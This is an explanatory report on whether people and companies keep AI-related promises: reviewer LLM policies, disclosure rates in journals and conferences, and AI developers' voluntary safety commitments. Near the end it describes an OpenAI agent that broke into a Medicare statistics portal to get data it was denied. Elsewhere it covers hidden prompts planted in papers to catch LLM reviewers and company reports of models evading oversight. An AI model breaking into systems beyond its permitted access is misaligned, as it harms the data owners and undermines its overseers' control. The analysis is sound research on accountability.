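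Clearer rules would help, but ICML's experience with Policy B suggests they won't solve the problem. ICML listed what reviewers could and couldn't do, with examples and a sample workflow. Even so, 36.5% of surveyed reviewers under Policy B reported at least one use that the policy specifically prohibited. For example, 14.8% had asked an LLM to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses, and 16.2% had used one to draft an outline or part of a review. Another 40.7% had used an LLM to check whether a paper was technically correct, which the policy didn't explicitly address.

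Self-reported breaches were more common under Policy B than under the ban. This may be because Policy B attracted people who like using LLMs. A partial ban may also be harder to keep, because someone who already has the paper open in a chatbot can break the rule by asking one more question. Some survey respondents made this argument for a complete ban, calling permitted uses a "slippery slope". Others replied that a rule nobody can enforce mainly punishes honest reviewers.

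Two months after the review period, 9.7% of surveyed reviewers said they were unsure which policy they had been under, although the conference had displayed it in the reviewing system and repeated it on every paper. A few may have been reluctant to say, but people who can't remember a promise are unlikely to feel much guilt about breaking it.

### Labels for human-made work

Labels that describe books and art as human-made have the same difficulty setting boundaries, and they usually rely on the maker's word. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a "Human Authored" certification for books in January 2025. Authors attest that a human wrote the text and are licensed to put the Guild's trademarked logo on the book. They may still use tools such as spelling and grammar checkers. Not By AI, a set of badges for writing, visual art and other work, is looser. Creators can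 display a badge if they estimate that humans made at least 90% of the work, though it's unclear how to measure that share for some works, such as paintings.

The Guild's trademark gives it a legal claim against anyone who misuses the logo, so a false attestation could have worse consequences for an author than breaking a promise to readers. But p remains low, because a finished book contains little evidence of how its author wrote it. Drafts, which helped to clear the Caine Prize's winner, are better evidence, but neither label routinely requires them. Readers can reasonably treat either label as evidence that the maker was willing to make the claim publicly, which is worth something, but not that anyone checked it.

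### How many signed entries used AI?

A judge or reader mostly wants to know the chance that a signed entry was made with AI. This depends on how many people used AI and how many of them are willing to sign falsely.

Suppose that 1,000 people want to enter a story competition and 400 of them used AI. The organiser requires a no-AI declaration. The 600 who didn't use AI all sign it. If half of the AI users sign falsely and the other half withdraw, the organiser receives 800 signed entries, of which 200 used AI. That is 25%. In general, if u is the share of people who used AI and f is the share of those people who sign falsely, the share of signed entries that used AI is

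uf / (1 − u + uf)

The table gives the result for three values of f. The last two columns assume the organiser runs every signed entry through a detector that catches 70% of AI entries and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones.

| AI users who sign falsely | Signed entries | Signed entries that used AI | Entries flagged by the detector | Flagged entries that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 720 | 16.7% | 114 | 26% |
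| 50% | 800 | 25% | 170 | 18% |
| 90% | 960 | 37.5% | 282 | 11% |

Without the declaration, 40% of entries would involve AI use. The declaration barely lowers that share if 90% of AI users are willing to sign falsely, but it cuts the share by more than half if only 30% are.

The shortlist could contain a higher share of stories written with AI than the full set of entries. If using AI doubles a story's chance of being shortlisted, then in the middle row 40% of shortlisted stories would have been written with AI, the same figure the organiser started with. If AI makes stories worse, the share would be lower on the shortlist than among all entries.

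The timing of the promise also matters. The example assumes that people sign after writing the story, when an honest AI user can only withdraw. If they promise before they start writing, some may write the story unaided instead. If all of the AI users who wouldn't lie did this, half of the AI users would still break the promise, but only 20% of the 1,000 entries would be written with AI. More importantly, the competition would gain 200 human-written stories.

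### Accusing people who signed honestly

The last column of the table shows that an organiser can trust any single accusation less when more people obey the declaration. The detector wrongly flags 30 honest entries in every row, but it flags fewer dishonest ones when fewer people lie. In the most honest group of entrants, about one accused person in four is innocent.

Real detectors may do better or much worse than this invented one. Fortune (2026) cites a study of 14 detectors in which the worst tools wrongly flagged up to half of human-written texts. Overall, the tools missed about 20% of AI-written texts, and about 52% of those that someone had edited by hand. In another study, detectors wrongly flagged English texts by non-native writers 61.3% of the time on average. At that rate, the detector in the example would flag 368 of the 600 honest entrants. Both studies date from 2023 and the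 best detectors have improved since, so these figures shouldn't be used to judge a current tool. But they show that a detector can do much worse for particular groups of people than its average accuracy suggests.

Even a low error rate can harm many people at a conference this large. If all 53,000 reviews under ICML's ban were written without AI, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag 530 of them. A study of 50,156 reviews, which Kim and colleagues cite, found that detectors often misclassified human reviews as AI-written when the reviewer had used an LLM only to polish the prose. A detector therefore can't show that anyone broke the rules under a policy that permits polishing.

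ICML punished reviewers only on the evidence of the hidden trace, which almost never implicates an innocent reviewer but misses most violations. Kim and colleagues used the detector to compare groups, where mistakes matter less because they affect both groups and nobody loses a paper over them. Using the trace for punishment and the detector for comparison seems right to me, but it means most people who break the promise will go unpunished.

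Hidden instructions can also do harm. The organisers of NeurIPS 2026, another large machine-learning conference, used them to enforce a rule against uploading papers to chatbots. Sören Auer, a computer scientist who noticed them, at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted them to manipulate reviewers. He told The Transmitter (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*) that other reviewers may have made the same mistake, and he argued elsewhere that a trap which "presumes bad faith" damages trust. Such a trap could also make cheating seem normal, if Cagala and colleagues are right about their German exam. However, Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, said that researchers there overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of careless AI-generated reviews.

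Using hidden text to catch students who use AI also takes more care than a single teacher may be able to give. The Financial News (2026) describes a teacher named Gibson who hid an instruction in white text. Two students objected to their penalties, and one had his reversed after showing that dark mode had affected how the hidden text appeared on his device.

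## Do people report their AI use when a rule asks them to?

Researchers who use AI to write journal articles rarely report it, even when the journal requires them to. Authors at machine-learning conferences report it far more often, though mostly for tasks like polishing their prose. Making every author answer a question about AI seems to have worked well at one of these conferences, but few authors have reported using AI when medical journals asked similar questions.

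### One disclosure for every 40 papers

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy in January 2025. Almost all of these policies let authors use AI if they disclosed it, and only 27 journals banned it.

He and Bu estimated AI use from the adjectives in abstracts. LLMs use some adjectives much more often than human writers do, so the overall mix of adjectives changes as more authors use LLMs. The researchers assumed that

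observed frequencies = (1 − α) × human frequencies + α × LLM frequencies

and looked for the value of α, the share of LLM text, that best fitted the abstracts. This works only for large groups of papers. It can't show whether a particular author used an LLM, or distinguish text that an LLM wrote from text that it polished. Formulaic human prose can also push the estimate up.

The estimated share grew about equally fast at journals with and without policies. That is weak evidence that disclosure rules fail. Of the journals that require disclosure, 96.8% allow authors to use AI for writing and editing, so an author who uses AI and discloses it is obeying the rule. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some papers in the policy group probably came out before the policy did.

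The number of disclosures is stronger evidence. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for terms such as "ChatGPT" and had an LLM judge whether each matching passage disclosed AI help with writing. Only 76 papers (0.1%) contained such a disclosure. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025. By then, the estimated share of AI text was about 40 times the disclosure rate.

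The 40-to-1 ratio probably exaggerates how many authors broke a rule. The count covers disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments, but many journals ask for them in a separate section before the references. It also leaves out AI use for coding or data analysis, and anything authors told editors only in a cover letter or submission form. Some of the 40 may have used AI only to correct grammar, which many journals don't require authors to disclose. But even if the search missed nine out of ten disclosures, the true disclosure rate in early 2025 would have been about 4%, compared with an estimated AI share of about 17%.

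Two thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with an AI policy, which is about what we'd expect if policies made no difference, since 70% of journals had one. The comparison is crude because some journals publish far more papers than others. He and Bu suggest that policies may be leading some researchers to declare their AI use, but *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) points out that their analysis doesn't establish this.

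Gray's *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) found a similar result in a different database. Of about 2.6 million articles from 2024, 1,551 (0.06%) disclosed LLM use, while more than 10% of that year's papers showed signs of it. Gray also cites a Springer Nature survey in which researchers said that about half of their LLM use went undisclosed, rising to more than three quarters among PhD students and early-career researchers.

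### Higher rates in computer science

In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found disclosures of AI use in 64% of 19,525 papers from ICLR 2026 and in 40% of 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. They used an LLM to find the disclosures, and it agreed with human readers on all 100 papers in a test.

The 64% isn't a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the other authors used an LLM. It is still hundreds of times higher than the rate He and Bu found, and there are several possible reasons for the gap:

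- ICLR told authors to disclose their use in both the paper and the submission form, so they met the question while submitting. EMNLP authors could disclose in a checklist. Many journals just publish a policy that authors may never read.
- ICLR had warned that it could reject papers without review for breaking its policy.
- Researchers in computer science tend to be more open to both using AI and disclosing it. They may also use it more.
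- ICLR required authors to disclose any LLM use at all. Editing appeared in 96.5% of its disclosures, and many journals wouldn't have required authors to report that.

These differences all occur together, so the comparison can't show which of them matters. It also mixes papers from different years and at different stages of review.

Fear of being caught probably had a limited effect. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe enforcement as lax. ICLR announced after reviews had begun that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed LLM use, but most authors had presumably written their disclosures by then. The organisers used detectors only to choose papers for closer inspection, and they acted only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as invented references. This protects innocent authors from detector errors, but it also means that the conference mostly catches careless authors,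 and someone who checks the LLM's work and hides its role is unlikely to be caught.

Some of the disclosures may also contain little information. Mohapatra and Pruthi found an identical three-paragraph statement in 95 ICLR submissions, and shared authorship didn't explain the repetition. The statement says that an LLM helped with the writing but had no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design. A detector classified the statement itself as AI-generated.

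The copied statement may still be true, since all 95 teams may have used an LLM only for polishing. But anyone who pastes in a ready-made paragraph also denies the AI uses it rules out, perhaps without checking with their co-authors. Almost half of all ICLR disclosures listed things the authors had not used AI for, although the researchers surveyed by Mohapatra and Pruthi considered this the least necessary detail.

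### When authors have to answer

If people fail to disclose AI use mainly because nobody asks, a compulsory question should solve the problem. Among medical journals, the JAMA Network began requiring authors to say whether they had used AI in 2023, and the BMJ Group made disclosure mandatory in April 2024. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues report the JAMA results in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, and AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues report the BMJ Group results in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) read a random sample of submissions to ICLR 2027, where a section on AI use became mandatory. Their results, from *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, are in the last row of the table.

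| Papers | Number examined | Disclosed AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Published in leading journals since 2023, mostly with AI policies | 75,172 | 0.1% |
| Submitted to 13 JAMA Network journals, 2023–2025, with a required question | 82,829 | 2.7% |
| Submitted to 49 BMJ Group journals, 2024, with mandatory disclosure | 25,114 | 5.7% |
| Accepted at EMNLP 2025, with disclosure in the text or a checklist | 3,216 | 40% |
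| Submitted to ICLR 2026, with disclosure in the paper and form | 19,525 | 64% |
| Submitted to ICLR 2027, with a mandatory section | 160 | 99% |

In 159 of the 160 papers sampled from ICLR 2027, authors reported using AI to help with the work. In the other, they reported it only as part of the method under study. None denied using AI, so with a sample of this size, the share of all such statements that deny it is probably below 2%. A year earlier, 36% of papers had no disclosure, and it's hard to believe that most of those authors had worked without AI. The mandatory section probably led many authors to disclose AI use they would otherwise not have mentioned, although AI use also grew during that year.

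The form's wording may have encouraged disclosure. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* lists the tasks for which authors must disclose AI use, such as refining hypotheses, implementing methods and interpreting results. Its sample statement begins "In this work, we used generative AI tools for", followed by a blank. An author would have to change this wording to deny using AI. In the 2027 sample, 98 papers reported AI use beyond help with the text and similar tasks, including 24 in which AI did research work largely by itself.

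The medical results show that a compulsory question alone isn't enough. The BMJ Group's 5.7% disclosure rate looks very low next to surveys in which 28% to 76% of researchers reported using AI (Maina, 2026, *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals*). The figures aren't directly comparable, because someone who uses AI at work may not have used it on a particular paper. But the BMJ submissions had nearly nine authors each on average, and AI use by any one of them would count.

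The American Association for Cancer Research looked for AI text in its own submissions, which gives a better comparison. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) reports that a detector flagged 23% of abstracts submitted to the association's journals in 2024, but only 0.22% of those submitted before ChatGPT came out, so few of the 2024 cases are likely to be false alarms. Fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their AI use, although disclosure was required for submission, according to a Nature report quoted by Price (2025) in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*.

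Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, found even less disclosure in published articles. They ran 7,251 articles from the journal JAMA Network Open through a different detector, which flagged 195 as having more than 10% AI-generated text. The share of articles flagged rose from zero in January 2022 to 11.3% in March 2025. Only six of the 195 (3.1%) disclosed using an LLM for writing.

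That detector is less reliable. Before LLMs became popular, it flagged as many as 2.2% of articles in a single month, and a false positive rate of 1% would account for about 70 of the 195. It also flagged only six of the 15 articles whose authors admitted using an LLM, so it may have missed many others.

Some disclosures to journals may never reach readers. Perlis and colleagues found that authors declared AI use in 4.1% of submissions to JAMA Network Open, but Wolfrath and colleagues found statements in only 0.2% of the journal's published articles. Part of the difference arises because Wolfrath and colleagues included articles from before ChatGPT existed and counted only help with writing. Still, studies that search published papers probably underestimate how often authors tell editors about AI use.

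More recent disclosure rates from single specialties are also low. *Ophthalmology Science* published 633 research articles between January 2024 and May 2026, and 28 of them (4.4%) disclosed AI help with writing, according to *Lexical Diffusion*.

### Why authors say nothing

Weaver, McNeice and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure*, give four possible reasons for a missing disclosure. An author may not have used AI, may have used it in ways they consider minor, may have decided to hide it, or may never have thought about disclosure. Readers can't tell deliberate concealment from the other three.

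The second is plausible because the rules are unclear. Matsubara (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that many journals require disclosure when authors use AI to "create, review, revise, or edit" but not to check grammar and spelling. A chatbot asked to fix a paragraph's grammar will often revise it too. Researchers also disagree about which uses should be disclosed. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure is for 21 tasks, from 1 (unnecessary) to 5 (always necessary). Generating synthetic data averaged 4.0, writing or editing code 3.0 and finding relevant literature 2.5, and the ratings for each varied widely.

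Authors disclose almost the opposite of what these researchers want to know. The researchers thought editing a paper for readability was among the tasks that least needed disclosure, yet it dominated the statements at both conferences. Only about 2% of statements mentioned synthetic data. Authors use AI far more often for editing than for synthetic data, so this doesn't prove that anyone hid anything. But Gray found a similar imbalance after accounting for how often people use AI for each task. In one study, about 80% of disclosures mentioned proofreading or editing and 3.5% mentioned generating text, a ratio of more than 20 to 1. In the Springer Nature survey, 28% of researchers had used AI for editing and 8% for producing drafts, a ratio of less than 4 to 1.

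People may also misreport their AI use because they misremember it. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) describes an experiment in which people came up with ideas or wrote sentences, sometimes with an AI's help. A week later, they often misremembered which were their own, especially when they had worked with the AI on part of the task. A research paper can take months, and the person who submits it may not know what all the co-authors did.

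Ahmetoglu and colleagues tested a form that asks authors about their AI use step by step and drafts a statement from their answers. The 31 academics who tried it produced fuller statements than they wrote unaided, and felt no less comfortable with them. This suggests that some omissions come from not knowing what to write. However, the academics had volunteered for a study about disclosure, so they probably had less to hide than most.

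Shame also discourages people from reporting their AI use. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite research in which students who felt guiltier about using AI were less willing to report it. In classes with vague rules, students felt anxious and embarrassed about whether to declare it. Guilt is therefore an unreliable motive for disclosure, since the people with the strongest scruples about using AI may also find it hardest to admit.

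### The penalty for candor

Authors who expect an honest disclosure to count against them are often right. In work that Leysen and colleagues review, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) found that people who disclose AI use are trusted less. Another study found that people see those who use AI as less competent. A line saying that AI tools had helped create a news article slightly lowered the ratings it received from human readers and from two LLMs.

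The penalty seems to depend on how much the AI did. Readers mark down AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing, and labels on news headlines do the most harm when people take them to mean that no human was involved. But in one 2026 experiment, machine-learning experts who knew whether a person, an LLM or both had written an abstract rated all three versions higher than experts who had to guess, and they most often preferred the LLM-edited version.

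Leysen and colleagues tested the penalty by having six AI models review 150 ICLR 2027 submissions, producing 23,652 reviews. They varied only the statement about AI use, from none, to help with writing, code or research, to an AI agent that planned and ran the experiments, to an AI that did everything.

Disclosing AI assistance did not detectably lower a paper's ratings. On a scale from 0 to 10, average ratings for papers that disclosed help with writing, code or research were between 0.07 points lower and 0.13 points higher than for the same papers with a statement of no AI use. Three of the six models that rated the papers gave significantly lower ratings when the statement described an AI agent. The largest drop was 0.48 points, from Gemini 4 Argon. All six models gave lower ratings when the statement said AI had done all the work.

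A half-point drop can matter for a paper near the cutoff. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference where one AI reviewer accepts the top 27.4% of papers and only one author at a time discloses using an agent. Where the penalty was clear, the share of previously accepted papers that the reviewer rejected was 8 to 18 percentage points higher with the disclosure than in a repeat review without it.

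These results may not apply to human reviewers, and Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether an AI-use statement changes a human reviewer's rating. A real conference also combines several opinions. But if people respond in a similar way, authors who relied on an agent can avoid a penalty without denying that they used AI. They can say that it helped with the writing, which is probably true.

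Disclosure can hurt authors for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that authors who disclose using AI for translation may reveal that they aren't native English speakers and could face bias. They suggest hiding such disclosures from reviewers, while Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences could withhold the whole disclosure statement from AI reviewers. Either change would reduce b, the gain from deceiving, without making anyone more honest.

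Disclosure can also protect authors. If a detector later flags their paper, they can point to a statement they made before anyone accused them.

### Turning silence into a false statement

An author who wants to hide AI use can stay silent unless the journal requires a yes-or-no answer. The author must then admit the use or write "no", and an editor who finds leftover chatbot text in the manuscript can compare it with that answer.

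Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 of 100 authors used AI and 30 of them disclose it voluntarily. Of the 70 papers without a disclosure, 50 (71%) involved AI. If a compulsory question leads half of those 50 authors to admit it, readers gain 25 disclosures. The remaining 45 authors answer "no", and 25 of those answers (56%) are false. The question makes disclosure much more complete, but readers still can't trust a "no".

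The example assumes that half of the silent authors would rather confess than lie. That may be optimistic, since the cancer journals' figures show that most of their AI users apparently didn't disclose, even though disclosure was mandatory. Some presumably lied, while others may have thought light editing didn't count.

Weaver and colleagues are consulting on a global standard that could require a statement from every author. Authors with no AI use to report would declare that they "did not use any AI that meets the threshold for disclosure". Supporters argue that, like declarations of no conflict of interest, this would remove the ambiguity left when authors say nothing. Opponents object that it would add paperwork and stigmatise AI by singling it out.

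The proposed threshold is a bigger weakness, because authors would decide for themselves which AI use is substantive. It covers use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. Someone who let a chatbot rewrite the discussion section could sign the declaration and believe it, so an editor would struggle to prove it false. ICLR's list leaves authors less to judge, because it names specific tasks, such as interpreting results, that they either did or didn't use AI for.

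More precise questions also make honest mistakes more likely. An author who has forgotten a chatbot session, or never knew about a co-author's, will now sign a false statement where they would once have left the disclosure blank. An editor who treats every wrong "no" as a lie will punish some of these people. Asking authors to keep a record as they work, and asking each co-author separately, would reduce mistakes and give people who deliberately hide their AI use fewer excuses.

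## Have AI developers kept their voluntary commitments?

AI developers have kept some of their voluntary commitments, but outsiders cannot tell whether they have kept many of the others. Eight of the 20 companies that promised to publish a safety framework had not done so by November 2025. Anthropic withdrew its best-known promise, to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, before reaching the stage where it would have been hardest to keep.

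### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they agreed to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The White House set no penalties and no procedure for checking compliance.

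Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using their original wording. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own published material showed it had met. For "empowering trust and safety teams", for example, it had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or real authority.

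Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled any disagreements. The scoring excluded leaks, journalism, outside analysis and anything released after 31 December 2024, so it doesn't cover the last two years.

| Company | Signed | Indicators met (of 30) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 24 | 80% |
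| Google | July 2023 | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 20 each | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 15 each | 50% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 13 | 43% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 11 | 37% |
| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 11 each | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 4 | 13% |

The published paper gives the average as 54%, though the individual scores it lists average 52.5%.

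Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the top three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) each met two of the three indicators. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. By contrast, every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell the models.

### Published evidence and actual conduct

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate published evidence, not necessarily that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could have excellent security and say nothing about it, partly because the details might help a thief. But secrecy probably doesn't explain all eleven zeros, since a company can disclose that it has a scheme for detecting disloyal insiders without revealing how it works, and only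 Anthropic disclosed having one.

A point also doesn't prove that a company kept its promise. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company was also doing something that worked against those steps. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

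Companies could also satisfy the wording with weak efforts. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reports that, a year after the first companies signed, Google, Microsoft and Meta all paid outsiders for finding flaws. Their schemes technically met the commitment but excluded important safety problems, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The same article reports that Microsoft and Meta didn't seem to test whether their models could copy themselves, an ability the commitments explicitly mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

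The totals also depend on how the researchers handled commitments that didn't apply. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. But companies that mostly don't develop models got zero for protecting model weights. The two scorers disagreed at first on about a quarter of their decisions, so a gap of a few points between two companies is weak evidence that one kept its commitments better.

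The study can't show whether the commitments changed companies' behavior, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for similar companies that didn't sign. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight about 44%, but companies that were already doing what the commitments call for may have been more willing to sign. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Inflection, the only one of the first seven signatories outside the Forum, scored 37%.

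### The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Outsiders could check whether companies kept this promise because it involved a specific document and a deadline. The framework had to set thresholds above which the company would consider risks intolerable and explain what it would do if a model came close to them. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

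About a week after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original 16 signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had failed to keep at least part of the promise. As of November 2025, eight of what were by then 20 signatories still had no framework, including all three Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

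*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, names six signatories without such a policy: Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM published a summary of its existing practices instead, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

At least two of these companies had seemed to understand what they were signing. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* quotes Inflection co-founder Reid Hoffman as looking forward to "discussing our safety framework" at the summit in France. Zhipu's chief executive called it "imperative" to prioritise robust safety measures.

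Twelve companies did publish frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Seoul promise can account for at most nine of these, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs.

Outsiders can easily check that a framework exists, but usually not whether the company follows it. Promises to give outsiders access may also be harder to keep. At the earlier Bletchley Park summit, in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. The following April, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

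### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy consisted mainly of if-then commitments: if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before going further. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards couldn't keep up.

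On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this commitment. It kept its existing safeguards but moved some of the stricter ones it had planned into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals that it described as nonbinding.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The company had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't establish that the risk was high either. One company acting alone might be unable to achieve some of the security needed for more capable models, and governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety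 restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. But the written promise was weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version widened this exception to let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people had still understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic hadn't corrected them.

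Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest statement to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a very costly pause.

The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic published its reasons. But under its new policy, Anthropic could publish a report concluding that a model's risk is unacceptably high and still release the model. That seems hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to deploy such a model.

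Anthropic had also revised the policy in smaller ways. In 2024 it reported several breaches that it had found itself, including a set of evaluations it finished three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the same month it activated its stricter security standard, it narrowed the standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Both changes may have been sensible, but a company can usually avoid breaking a commitment if it is free to revise it.

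Anthropic's actions since February look better than the rewrite of its pledge might suggest. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause is narrower than the old pledge, which also covered training, but by then Anthropic had no explicit commitment to pause at all.

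Anthropic has also met a roadmap goal early. It aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks of its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that was at least as good as all its outside bug hunters combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October 2026. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, so this is only modest evidence that it can hold itself to a promise.

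### OpenAI reports its agents' misconduct

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI introduced a voluntary process for reporting misalignment, its term for cases such as AI models acting without authorization or evading oversight. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on behavior from the previous six months. In early October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said more would follow but none would be as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). By 16 October, OpenAI had disclosed four more. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI classed two of these as "critical" but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened.

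One delay became a diplomatic problem. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, so it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to parliament.

| Date in Australia (2026) | Days since the breach | Event |
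|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August | 54 | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | 84 | Agency staff notice the email |
| 19 September | 92 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |

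OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The delay in finding it may be understandable, because OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of past agent runs, but the delay in reporting it is harder to excuse. OpenAI emailed its report to an inbox for security tips from the public and described the problem as a "security vulnerability". The email did explain that an OpenAI model had got into the server, and it offered a briefing.

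Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and had done so in an unacceptable way. OpenAI responded that "our models took actions we did not intend", according to the Associated Press' *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the agent accessed personal information. The government itself took nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office, and its security agencies hadn't detected the breach.

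Despite the delay, it isn't clear that OpenAI broke a voluntary commitment. In the Seoul text, companies agree only "to work toward information sharing", with no deadline and no duty to notify victims.

The government might never have learned of the breach if OpenAI hadn't looked for it. The number of incidents a company publishes is therefore a poor measure of its safety, because a company that searches less, or doesn't report what it finds, will look safer. Researchers face a similar problem when they disclose AI use and readers trust them less for it.

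### The case for voluntary commitments

One argument for voluntary commitments is that they give outsiders a standard to measure companies against. Wang and colleagues could score 16 companies, and METR could name the signatories that had no framework, only because the promises were public. Such findings can embarrass a company even when nobody can punish it.

Commitments can also spread good practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. Anthropic says that its policy led it to build better filters for blocking help with chemical and biological weapons, and that some other companies have since built similar filters. Anthropic has an interest in saying so and might have built the filters anyway, but making a launch depend on a written requirement plausibly gave staff a reason to finish the work.

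Promises can also become law. Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. Lawmakers could see what companies were already able to do before requiring it. Several people told Transformer that the White House commitments were a good first step for this reason and because companies can make promises faster than legislatures can pass laws. Chris Painter of METR thought the commitments wouldn't be enough, and that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth."

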